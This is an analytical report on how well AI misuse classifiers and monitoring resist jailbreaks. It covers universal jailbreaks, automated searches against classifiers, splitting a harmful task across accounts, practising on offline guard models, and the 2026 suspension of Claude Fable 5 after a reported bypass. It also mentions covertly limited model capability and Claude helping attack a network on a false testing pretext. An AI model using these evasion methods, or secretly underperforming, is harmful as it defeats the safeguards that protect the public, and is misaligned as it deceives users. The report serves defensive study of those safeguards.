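Getting past a classifier may require the model to work in an awkward way, which can make its answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on the old design. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics. The model got 74.2% of the questions right normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

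These losses are larger than they may look, because guessing would score about 25% on these four-option questions. The model normally scored 49 points above guessing, but only about 7 points above it under the first attack and about 24 under the second. An attacker who used the first method would have received mostly wrong answers to difficult questions.

Wrong answers especially hinder the non-experts Anthropic worries about, because they can't tell which parts to trust. An expert could notice some of the errors and ask again. GPQA is only a rough guide to either case, since choosing among four options is different from writing a long practical procedure.

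Developers also can't count on this effect. The two attacks differed by almost 17 points, and the researchers expect that attackers could find methods that do less damage. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* provides evidence that some already have. The universal jailbreaks AISI found in its tests extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

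### How long outside experts need

AISI works with leading AI companies to test their safeguards. It used requests related to biological weapons to test two leading systems released six months apart, and UKTN reported a roughly 40-fold increase in jailbreak time between the two.

AISI reports tests of two systems, which it doesn't name. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the earlier system, while jailbreaking the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. Two tests can't show a trend across the industry, but they do show that a company can make a universal jailbreak much slower to find, even for specialists.

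Other systems have improved much less. Simple jailbreaks that anybody could find still worked on some recent ones. Protection can also vary by subject within a single system. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies build many of their extra classifiers for particular dangers, so an attacker who asks about something else may face only the model's refusal training.

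Cyber safeguards have since become slower to beat as well, at least in one case. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final version worked. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before the update, and nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed that the update helped.

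More capable models are not automatically safer. AISI compared models' capability, measured by GPQA scores, with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness. AISI thinks the effort companies put into safeguards matters much more. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if it can read a language or code that its monitor can't, and Ball and colleagues studied this kind of gap.

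These times aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's 30 hours. AISI's testers are specialists who work closely with the developers, while the bounty participants had varied experience and reported their own hours. The systems and questions also differed.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind report

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted similar designs, but they publish different kinds of evidence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes new classifiers that read the activations of Sol and Terra, the two stronger models in the family. According to a summary by NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, the system pauses an answer when the activations look suspicious, and a separate check determines whether the answer may continue. In another monitor, a fast classifier flags conversations about biology or cyber security, and a slower model then checks whether an answer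 breaks the rules.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. "Potentially harmful" activity can include legitimate security work, so attacks aren't necessarily ten times less likely to succeed. Interpreting the figure requires knowing how many of the extra blocks were correct and how many attacks still got through.

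OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, measured in Nvidia A100 equivalents, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. That equals running one A100 for about 80 years. This effort shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it doesn't measure how well the safeguards held up.

OpenAI ran an adaptive jailbreak test on Sol without its classifiers, and the model performed about as well as its recent predecessors. If the finished product is harder to jailbreak than earlier ones, the improvement must come mostly from the classifiers and other safeguards around the model.

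Google DeepMind is more explicit about the limits of its method. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. The study covers requests for help with cyber attacks, and its probes read only the user's input.

Researchers found that probes trained on short prompts often fail on long ones. A simple probe averages its scores over the entire text, so a short harmful passage can have little effect on the score of a long document. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 6 and the other 9,950 tokens score −1. The average is about −0.97, so the probe classifies the document as harmless. Training on long texts would help, but it costs more than ten times as much as training on short ones.

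Google's researchers instead changed how the probe combines its scores. One version, called MultiMax, calculates several kinds of score for each token, finds the highest score of each kind across all tokens, and adds these together. In the example, a probe with one kind of score would return 6. Another version, similar to Anthropic's smoothing, averages the scores within windows of 10 tokens and takes the highest average. Anthropic compared probes on conversations of at most 20,000 tokens, so its results provide little evidence about the much longer inputs that worried Google's researchers.

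Google's cascade also works somewhat differently from Anthropic's. With s as the probe's score and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the system:

- allows the request if s ≤ τ₁;
- asks a Gemini model to decide if τ₁ < s < τ₂;
- blocks the request if s ≥ τ₂.

Google's probe can block a request by itself when its confidence is very high, whereas Anthropic's probe only sends suspicious exchanges to a second check. In Google's tests, the best probes were about as accurate as Gemini models used as judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of requests where the probe was uncertain to Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide.

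These results come from fixed sets of harmful and harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues write that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate" of attackers who adapt. They cite Nasr and colleagues for the view that reducing it significantly is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

Anthropic makes a much stronger claim for a system that also relies on a probe. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's system also checks the answer and adds a second classifier trained for the task. The subject probably matters too. A request for help attacking a computer network can look almost the same as a request from someone defending it, while very few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. AISI suggests that subjects with fewer harmless uses may be easier to protect without blocking legitimate users.

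## Does making attacks costly amount to security?

UK AISI's blog post *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, about the automated attack that beat Constitutional Classifiers, reports that the institute's red team has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested. Developers who rely on classifiers mostly accept that someone will bypass the classifiers. They claim that an attack can take so much time and money, and carry such a risk of discovery, that few people will complete one.

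### Why cost might be enough

Someone attacking a model that runs on a company's servers has to send every attempt to that company, so they cannot practise on it in private. Even failed attacks give the company information, because it can record each attempt along with the classifier's output.

The company can then close the account. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026). That is almost eight times the 1.45 million reported in the page's previous edition for the preceding six months. These totals include every kind of policy violation, so they don't show how many of the banned users were attempting jailbreaks.

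A company can also fix the weakness an attacker used. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarises a report on misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. In each case Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards. Only one case involved its strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos, and it was distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Better safeguards may have kept other attackers away from those models. But Anthropic can report only the misuse it noticed, and The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had limited Mythos to a small number of organisations.

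Finally, attackers have limited time and money. A fraudster who would need a month to get past a classifier may use a weaker model or give up on AI. However, these limits now constrain attackers less than they did. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes AI as letting cyber attackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources.

### How many accounts would an attack take?

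A rough calculation shows how much account closures could add to the cost. Red-teamers made 5 high-risk findings in 569,000 queries against Anthropic's two-stage cascade, or one per 114,000 queries. If an attacker sends Q queries, the classifier flags a share f of them and the company closes an account after k flags, the attacker needs about

Q × f / k

accounts. Suppose the classifier flags a fifth of the attempts. The attacker then collects about 22,800 flags, which use up about 2,300 accounts if the company closes each one after 10 flags, but only about 23 if it waits for 1,000. At an invented price of $20 per account, the first attack costs $46,000 in accounts and the second $460.

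The company's choice of k therefore matters as much as a hundredfold change in classifier quality. But a strict rule also affects honest users. Someone whose harmless exchanges trigger a flag once in 2,000 would collect 10 flags after about 20,000 exchanges, which is nearly three years at 20 a day. A toxicologist who triggers a flag in 2% of exchanges would lose the account in 25 days at the same rate.

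The figure of 114,000 queries is also uncertain. It is based on only five findings, so even if they were independent, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 49,000 to 350,000. The red-teamers also had permission, so they had less reason than a real attacker to avoid flags.

Four things can change the estimate much more than this. The table roughly illustrates three of them. All its inputs are invented except the query counts of 114,000 and 660,000.

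| Situation | Queries sent to the service | Share flagged | Accounts needed, closure after 10 flags | Accounts needed, closure after 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search on the live service | 114,000 | 20% | about 2,300 | about 23 |
| Practice on an offline copy first | 1,000 | 20% | 20 | 1 |
| Adapting a method someone else shared | 50 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Automated search | 660,000 | 50% | 33,000 | 330 |

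Anyone can download an open guard model and test attacks on the offline copy without leaving a record at the company that uses the model. Keeping the classifier secret helps, but Hackett and colleagues found that practicing on an open detector improved some attacks on a closed product.

Sharing a jailbreak reduces the average effort per attacker, because only one person has to find it. The Indian Express reports that some jailbreaks circulate widely online, but that some people keep theirs private so that companies won't fix the weakness.

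Closing an attacker's accounts is less of a penalty when accounts are cheap. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The strict rule in the example requires 2,300 accounts, about a tenth as many. These companies were well funded, and Anthropic did eventually identify the accounts, but some attackers could clearly obtain 2,300.

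Automated search makes queries cheap. The search that beat Constitutional Classifiers used about 660,000 queries and cost about $330, or a twentieth of a cent per query. UK AISI ran it on accounts exempt from bans, and expects that repeated flags would have gotten ordinary accounts banned. The attack also required a lot of expertise. Developing it took months, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with UK AISI's help.

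The cost of an attack depends at least as much on how the company handles accounts as on the classifier. If a company puts an open guard model in front of a chatbot that anyone can use without logging in, accounts add nothing to that cost.

### Schulhoff's case against guardrails

The best-known criticism of the idea that making attacks harder amounts to security is Sander Schulhoff's *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*. Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a prompt-injection competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks, and took part in the study by Nasr and colleagues. He thinks guardrails don't work and gives three main reasons why requiring more effort from attackers doesn't change that.

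He starts by estimating the number of possible prompts for a model like GPT-5 at a 1 followed by a million zeroes, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. If a guardrail caught 99% of them, the number it missed would still have 999,998 zeroes, and nobody could test more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

The size of this number matters less than it seems to, because almost all those prompts are gibberish that no attacker would send, and a tester can estimate a catch rate from a sample, as pollsters do with voters. A reader who commented on the essay made another good point, that there are also endless ways to trick a person, but someone who notices two or three attempts becomes harder to fool. A service can crudely imitate this by closing accounts when it notices attempts.

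Schulhoff is on firmer ground when he criticises the sample, because vendors usually get their 99% from static tests.

His second reason is that guardrails didn't discourage the people in his live contests, even when they made the task take longer. But contestants sign up to attack, often for prize money, and the organisers want them to keep trying, whereas a criminal risks losing accounts and being identified. The contests show that difficulty alone doesn't stop motivated people, but not how many would continue if each failure carried a penalty. There is little public evidence on that.

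Schulhoff also worries that guardrails make buyers overconfident. He describes a typical sale, though he admits his account is somewhat speculative. A vendor runs an automated attack on a company's AI system, finds alarming failures, as such tools always do, and then sells the company a guardrail against them.

Overconfidence in a guardrail can outweigh the protection it provides. Suppose a guardrail stops 90% of attacks, and the buyer trusts it enough to give an AI agent access to systems where each successful attack does 20 times as much damage. A tenth as many attacks then succeed, but the expected damage doubles. An honest vendor could avoid creating this overconfidence by publishing results against adaptive attackers.

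Schulhoff mainly criticizes products sold to ordinary companies. He says that only the laboratories can prevent their models from giving out harmful information. He also says that stopping a model from discussing weapons is easier than protecting an agent, because a developer can tell a model never to discuss bombs but can't tell an agent never to send email. His argument is therefore weaker against a classifier like Anthropic's, which a laboratory builds for a narrow subject and connects to its own account records. Like the vendors, he has a commercial interest in the debate, since he sells courses and red-teaming services.

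### Is 99% a failing grade?

Simon Willison objects to treating a high block rate as security. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he discusses products that claim to stop 95% of attacks and writes that in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". He applies the same argument to 99% in a later post (Willison, 2025).

Willison compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into something like a web form. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending their own commands and the user's text to the database separately. A programmer who learns of a mistake can correct it and restore 100% protection. Willison argues that if the fix worked only 99% of the time, no online service that used a SQL database would be safe.

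The best reply is that security also includes many imperfect measures, such as spam filters and fraud checks on bank cards. A bank can tolerate some fraud because each loss is limited and often reversible. A 99% fix for SQL injection would be much less tolerable, because an attacker could scan millions of websites for the 1% of cases it misses and copy a whole database after one success. Whether 99% is a failing grade depends on how much one success is worth to the attacker and how much time and money they spend on the 99 failed attempts.

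The SQL fix also has no equivalent for a model that has to read instructions and data as one text. Willison would agree, and he concludes that developers shouldn't build systems in which a successful injection could do irreversible harm. That is good advice for an email agent, but it is harder for a laboratory to follow when the danger comes from what the model knows.

In a 2026 test, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an AI assistant and make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of protective instructions. According to Willison, about 6,000 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, they rule out a success rate above about 0.05% per attempt for attackers like these. Willison was impressed and credits the laboratories' training of their models, but he points out that the result doesn't guarantee protection against a more sophisticated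 attacker.

Experience with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, supports that caution. Its auto mode uses a classifier to decide which actions the agent may take without asking the user. In a test Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 injection attempts against three recent models failed. Willison wrote about the test on 8 August and asked for independent confirmation. On 27 August he described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time.

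Rehberger's attack caused the agent to run harmful code, although it wasn't strictly a prompt injection because the model never followed instructions planted by the attacker. The success rate was below about 0.4% on one set of attacks but 80% for a method outside that set. This is the strongest evidence for Willison's side, since an attacker needs only one method that works.

### Three filters in a row

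Developers often reply that no single filter has to be perfect. Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack must get past all of them. If their failures are independent, the share that gets through is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

But an attack that fools one filter may well fool another. If an attack that beats the first filter beats each further one half the time, the result is

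0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%.

Suppose three filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors were independent, one attack in 1,000 would get past all three. If they tend to miss the same attacks, the rate might instead be one in 40. Over 20 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 2% at the first rate and 40% at the second. The extra filters still help, since one filter alone would let through 10%, but multiplying the three error rates would understate the attacker's success rate by a factor of 25.

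In The Indian Express, an Anthropic spokesperson said of Claude's layers of protection that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." That is true of any system with separate checks. It is more useful to know how much beating one check raises an attack's chance of beating the next, which depends on how different the checks are.

Cunningham and colleagues compared their classifiers' scores on recorded jailbreak attempts. Two text classifiers gave more similar scores than a text classifier and a probe did, so adding a second text classifier helped less than adding the probe. The developers had trained all of them on similar examples, so the difference probably came from the probe reading activations instead of text.

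The people who made these attempts weren't trying to beat that particular combination. An attacker who knows about both checks will look for attacks that both miss. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) found in *STACK* that a layered pipeline stopped every attempt using a strong ordinary attack, but let through 71% of the harmful requests when the attack was tailored to its layers.

Layers can also fail together if the service reveals which one blocked an attempt, because the attacker can then defeat each one separately, as in the earlier example of an attack with three parts. A developer can make this harder by returning the same refusal after the same delay, whichever layer blocked the attempt.

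Checks that use quite different information should overlap least in the attacks they miss. For example, if an attack text gets past every classifier, a check on account history can still catch the account because it has triggered 500 flags in a week.

### Monitoring across many exchanges

A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't detect such a pattern or a harmful task that a user has divided into harmless-looking parts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much attackers gain by dividing tasks. They wrote 50 difficult multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology that well-guarded models usually refused and small unguarded models usually got wrong. A small model then broke each question into parts, sent the parts to a stronger model and combined the answers.

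Attackers have more reason to divide a question into parts when a model is better at refusing. GPT-5 correctly answered 1.3% of the questions when asked directly. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and dividing the questions raised it to 50.6%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused less, ordinary jailbreaks worked slightly better than dividing the questions.

Brown and colleagues propose keeping a record of each user's queries and answers and blocking the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. They call the early results promising, but their attackers kept a considerable advantage. The approach also assumes the user keeps the same account.

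Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tried to do without accounts. Their system compares each new request with all earlier ones, whoever sent them. It uses two encoders, models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how close two texts are. The researchers trained one encoder to place parts of the same harmful project close together even if they are worded very differently. The other encoder, which they left unchanged, measures ordinary similarity and keeps the system from flagging people who merely share a topic.

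In a simulated stream of requests, TwinGate detected more than 76% of the harmful projects and flagged fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. Adaptive attacks succeeded 18% of the time. These are good results for a system that has no information about who is asking. But a 0.2% rate would produce 20,000 false flags in 10 million exchanges, four times as many as Anthropic's 0.05% rate. The same three models broke up the tasks in both the training and the test data, which may have made new projects easier to recognise.

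Later the same year, Bowen Sun, TwinGate's first author, published a much more pessimistic result with a different team. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two situations. In the first, three unrelated people each ask for one harmless part of a task. In the second, a single attacker asks for the same parts through three accounts and combines the answers outside the service. The service receives identical requests in both cases, so no analysis of those requests can distinguish the two situations.

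The service might still use account age. If honest users return with established accounts and attackers arrive on new ones, the service can be stricter with new accounts. Sun, Zhao and colleagues prove that this can work against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries. It stops working if many honest users are also new, or if the attacker can try again and learn from what the service blocks.

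Arithmetic shows why. Their 91 test tasks have about four parts each. Suppose the service blocks 1% of honest requests for such parts and can't tell them from the attacker's, so it blocks 1% of the attacker's requests too. The attacker then gets all four parts at the first attempt with probability 0.99⁴, or about 96%. If the attacker can retry each blocked part once, this rises to about 99.96%.

The experiments gave similar results. The researchers tested ten defences, setting limits of 1% on the share of honest requests for the parts attackers needed that could be blocked, and 0.5% for unrelated requests. Every defence either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task the defences hadn't seen before, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. The benchmark was harsher than TwinGate's because it included 11,393 honest requests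 for exactly the parts attackers needed, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

Monitoring is more promising against an automated search for a jailbreak than against a task divided into parts. Someone who divides a task into four parts may send only four requests, all of which look innocent. An automated search sends hundreds of thousands of related requests, many of which trigger flags. UK AISI therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns across traffic, and expects that improving classifiers for single exchanges will not be enough. The Indian Express notes that companies still have to examine an enormous volume of activity and are wary of barring legitimate users.

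Sun, Zhao and colleagues conclude that a service needs something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable links between identities, a cost for each new identity or control over how people use the answers. Checking identity documents or requiring a payment history would provide the first two, with some loss of privacy and access. These measures would also raise the price of an account in the earlier calculation, so they help against both kinds of attack.

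### Patching after the first success

If some attacks will always succeed, a developer can try to make each method work only briefly. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposes this instead of trying to build a defence that never fails. The developer watches for successful jailbreaks, has a language model write many imitations of each one, and retrains the classifier on them.

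The researchers tested the idea on six known types of jailbreak and three language models. They gave the defence one successful example of each type, and a language model tried to produce 1,000 imitations of it. Retraining the input classifier on these imitations cut the success rate of the same types of attack more than 240-fold. It also gave a more than 15-fold reduction for variants that the researchers had prepared but left out of the training. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

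The imitations accounted for much of the benefit. Retraining on the original examples alone left attacks with an average success rate of 12%, while adding the imitations lowered it to about 1.3%.

This is the best reply to Schulhoff's remark that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain". A patch can generalise beyond the attack that prompted it, but the variants in the test were fixed in advance, and nobody searched for a way past the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the patching works might design attacks around it. Kanwat later searched for attacks against a retrained guard, and the results support this concern.

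Evidence from deployed systems is mixed. Davies says his team at AISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers, to find and fix a number of attacks. Both companies have also developed measures against AISI's automated search. But AISI warns that the search is a general way of finding attacks, so a company can't remove the threat by blocking the particular jailbreaks the search has produced.

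Patches can also be slow. Willison reports that Microsoft had 144 days to deal with a prompt injection that copied itself between Word documents, and still had no fix for the whole class of attack. Sometimes a company has reasons to leave a gap open. The security company LayerX told Anthropic that Claude would attack a network if the user claimed to be testing its defences. The Indian Express reports that the gap was still open weeks later, and notes that closing it could also hinder people who really are testing their own networks.

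Rapid patching also depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. In Peng and colleagues' set-up, a slower check finds the harmful answer after the user has received it. If that check also classifies the answers as harmless, the attacker can continue for much longer.

### Who needs only one success, and who shares the method

The same defence can be strong against an attacker who needs many answers and weak against one who needs a single answer. Suppose 5% of attempts get past a classifier, it flags the other 95%, and the company closes accounts after 10 flags. Someone who needs one answer makes 20 attempts on average, gets 19 flags and uses two accounts. A fraud operation that needs 1,000 answers makes 20,000 attempts and uses about 1,900 accounts. Getting past such a classifier would be very expensive for a company copying Claude through millions of exchanges.

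A reliable jailbreak reduces this difference, because an attacker who has found one can reuse it to get many answers with little extra effort. Developers therefore have good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Patching is also most useful against these, since the attacker loses all the work of finding the jailbreak when the company fixes the weakness.

It also matters whether the attacker publishes the method. If 10,000 people use a published jailbreak that took 114,000 queries to find, the search works out to about 11 queries per user. Most of those people could never have found it themselves. But the company can also learn from the published method what to fix. A private method has fewer users and may last much longer.

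If 1,000 people used a public jailbreak once a day and the company fixed it after two days, it would produce 2,000 harmful answers. A private jailbreak that five people used once a day for 400 days would produce the same number. The second group is probably more dangerous, because people who can find a jailbreak and keep it secret are likely to be more skilled and better organised. Counting the jailbreaks that circulate online will miss this group.

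Peng and colleagues recognise that patching works well against harms that build up gradually, such as spam or fraud, because a company can respond before the total becomes large. It works less well when a single answer can do great damage. A ban after ten flags or a patch the next morning comes too late if the attacker already has that answer and the skill to use it.

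## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show?

In June 2026, one of the strongest AI models was withdrawn for almost three weeks because of one reported bypass. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June with stricter classifiers than on any of its earlier models. Three days later, the US government restricted it after researchers at Amazon reported getting past its safeguards. Anthropic replied that some bypasses are unavoidable and that it aimed to keep them narrow or expensive. Until then, mostly researchers had argued about whether that is good enough, but now a government had to decide.

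### How Anthropic protected the model

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to keep that ability from the general public. When a classifier flagged a request, the system usually passed it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

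With this fallback, a false positive disrupts users less than a refusal would, because they still get an answer. That helps explain why Anthropic could accept a wide "safety margin", in which the classifiers deliberately block requests that are probably harmless. The margin was wide enough to interfere with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts and Opus 4.8 answered others. The fallback rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%.

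Anthropic had also covertly limited how much Fable 5 could help with AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company dropped the secrecy within a day or so of the launch, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". A hidden limit gives attackers less feedback to learn from, but honest users can't tell why their results are poor.

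The other main safeguard was monitoring. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. In its statement of 12 June, which IT-Online printed in full, Anthropic admitted that this policy had real drawbacks with customers. By September, AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, had announced a partial way round the requirement. Eligible customers would be able to use Fable 5.1, the next version, while keeping their data in a cloud environment they control. How well Anthropic can monitor these customers will depend on what it can still see in that environment.

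Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total. According to the same statement, nobody found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

### From a report to a shutdown

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told Anthropic about the bypass promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day, but stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, according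 to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and included no details of the threat.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

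### Was the bypass dangerous?

The government didn't publish the order or its reasons when it acted, Just Security noted. Reuters reporters later saw a copy of the letter. Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. A source close to the company denied that it had refused, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

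The order is poor evidence of how serious the bypass was, because the bypass may not have been the only reason for it. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links it to worries about China getting hold of Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. Officials had learned that Anthropic was giving more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecoms company they suspected of links to China. S&P Global (2026) also reports that in July the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau told a House committee that the order had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one.

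Amazon hasn't helped settle the question. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that the company doesn't share the details.

Anthropic mainly argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models Anthropic tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

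Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's paper after Anthropic shared it with her, gives the most useful outside assessment. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The requests that got through were ones defenders make every day. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing repairs. In her view, this wasn't a bypass of the guardrails, and no one could remove the ability without making the model worse at defence.

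Moussouris has no obvious reason to underrate the danger, and she sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department. But Anthropic chose her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. By her account, her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so they could speak from experience about what other models can do but not about what Amazon had found. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions a second researcher who claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 within days, but critics of the order said nobody had demonstrated access to dangerous new capabilities.

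Anthropic calls the exposed behaviour routine defensive work, but this is inconsistent with its own list of what the classifiers should block. That list, which Anthropic published after the model's return, includes developing exploits. By that policy, the classifiers should have blocked the exploit demonstration, even if it was harmless.

The other problem is that the flaws were easy to find. Finding a flaw that weaker models can also find doesn't show whether the same technique would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can. Testing that would require harder code, and Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. The evidence therefore supports the claim that nobody had shown a serious bypass much more strongly than the claim that this technique could never become one.

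The two sides also applied different standards. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic said that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all of the industry's new releases. One official gave Axios a narrower version of the government's position, saying that other models weren't a comparable threat because they did not surpass the level set by Mythos. It is reasonable to be stricter with more dangerous abilities, but that makes it important to establish whether a bypass reaches them. The public evidence doesn't show that this one did.

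### What a 99% block rate says about a changed technique

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic had trained the classifier, in consultation with the government, to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

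Anthropic also says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls, so it had no obvious motive to flatter the company. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and it doesn't include the test results.

The 99% figure applies only to a known technique, and Anthropic gives no figure for changed versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier blocks 99% of attempts that use the original technique but only 80% of those that use a changed one. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts with changed versions then has about a 99% chance of getting at least one through. The retrained judge that Li and colleagues studied had a similar gap between original and changed attacks.

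The new classifier probably catches some variations on the technique in the report, not just the exact technique. It targets a kind of behaviour, and Anthropic admits that it flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did, which suggests the boundary moved well beyond that technique. To find out how many variations it catches, testers would have to attack the new version and adapt to its responses. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne for people to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which could provide part of the answer, especially if the company also publishes how many attempts failed.

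The fallback also makes the figure less impressive. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's own tests, so blocking may hardly change the answer for the flaws in Amazon's report. The new classifier reduces risk only when Fable 5 would have found something that Opus 4.8 can't.

Moussouris objected to the fix for a different reason. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that defenders' daily work is routine coding and debugging, and that the new classifier sends some of it to a weaker model. Most organisations will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use foreign or open models with fewer restrictions. Her argument is weaker for flaws that only the strongest models can find, and strongest for flaws that other models can find too, because blocking those requests slows defenders and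 barely affects attackers. Neither she nor Anthropic says how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags, so it's hard to judge how much defenders lost.

She also suspects that attackers learn something from whether a request is denied. An attacker who sees the notice that a request went to Opus 4.8 does learn that the request was flagged, and earlier experiments showed how much attackers benefit from such feedback. Hiding the notice would bring back the complaints about covert limits.

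### Fewer false alarms in biology

Fable 5's biology safeguards were even broader than its cyber safeguards. At launch they blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company preferred this to delaying the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's own assessments showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

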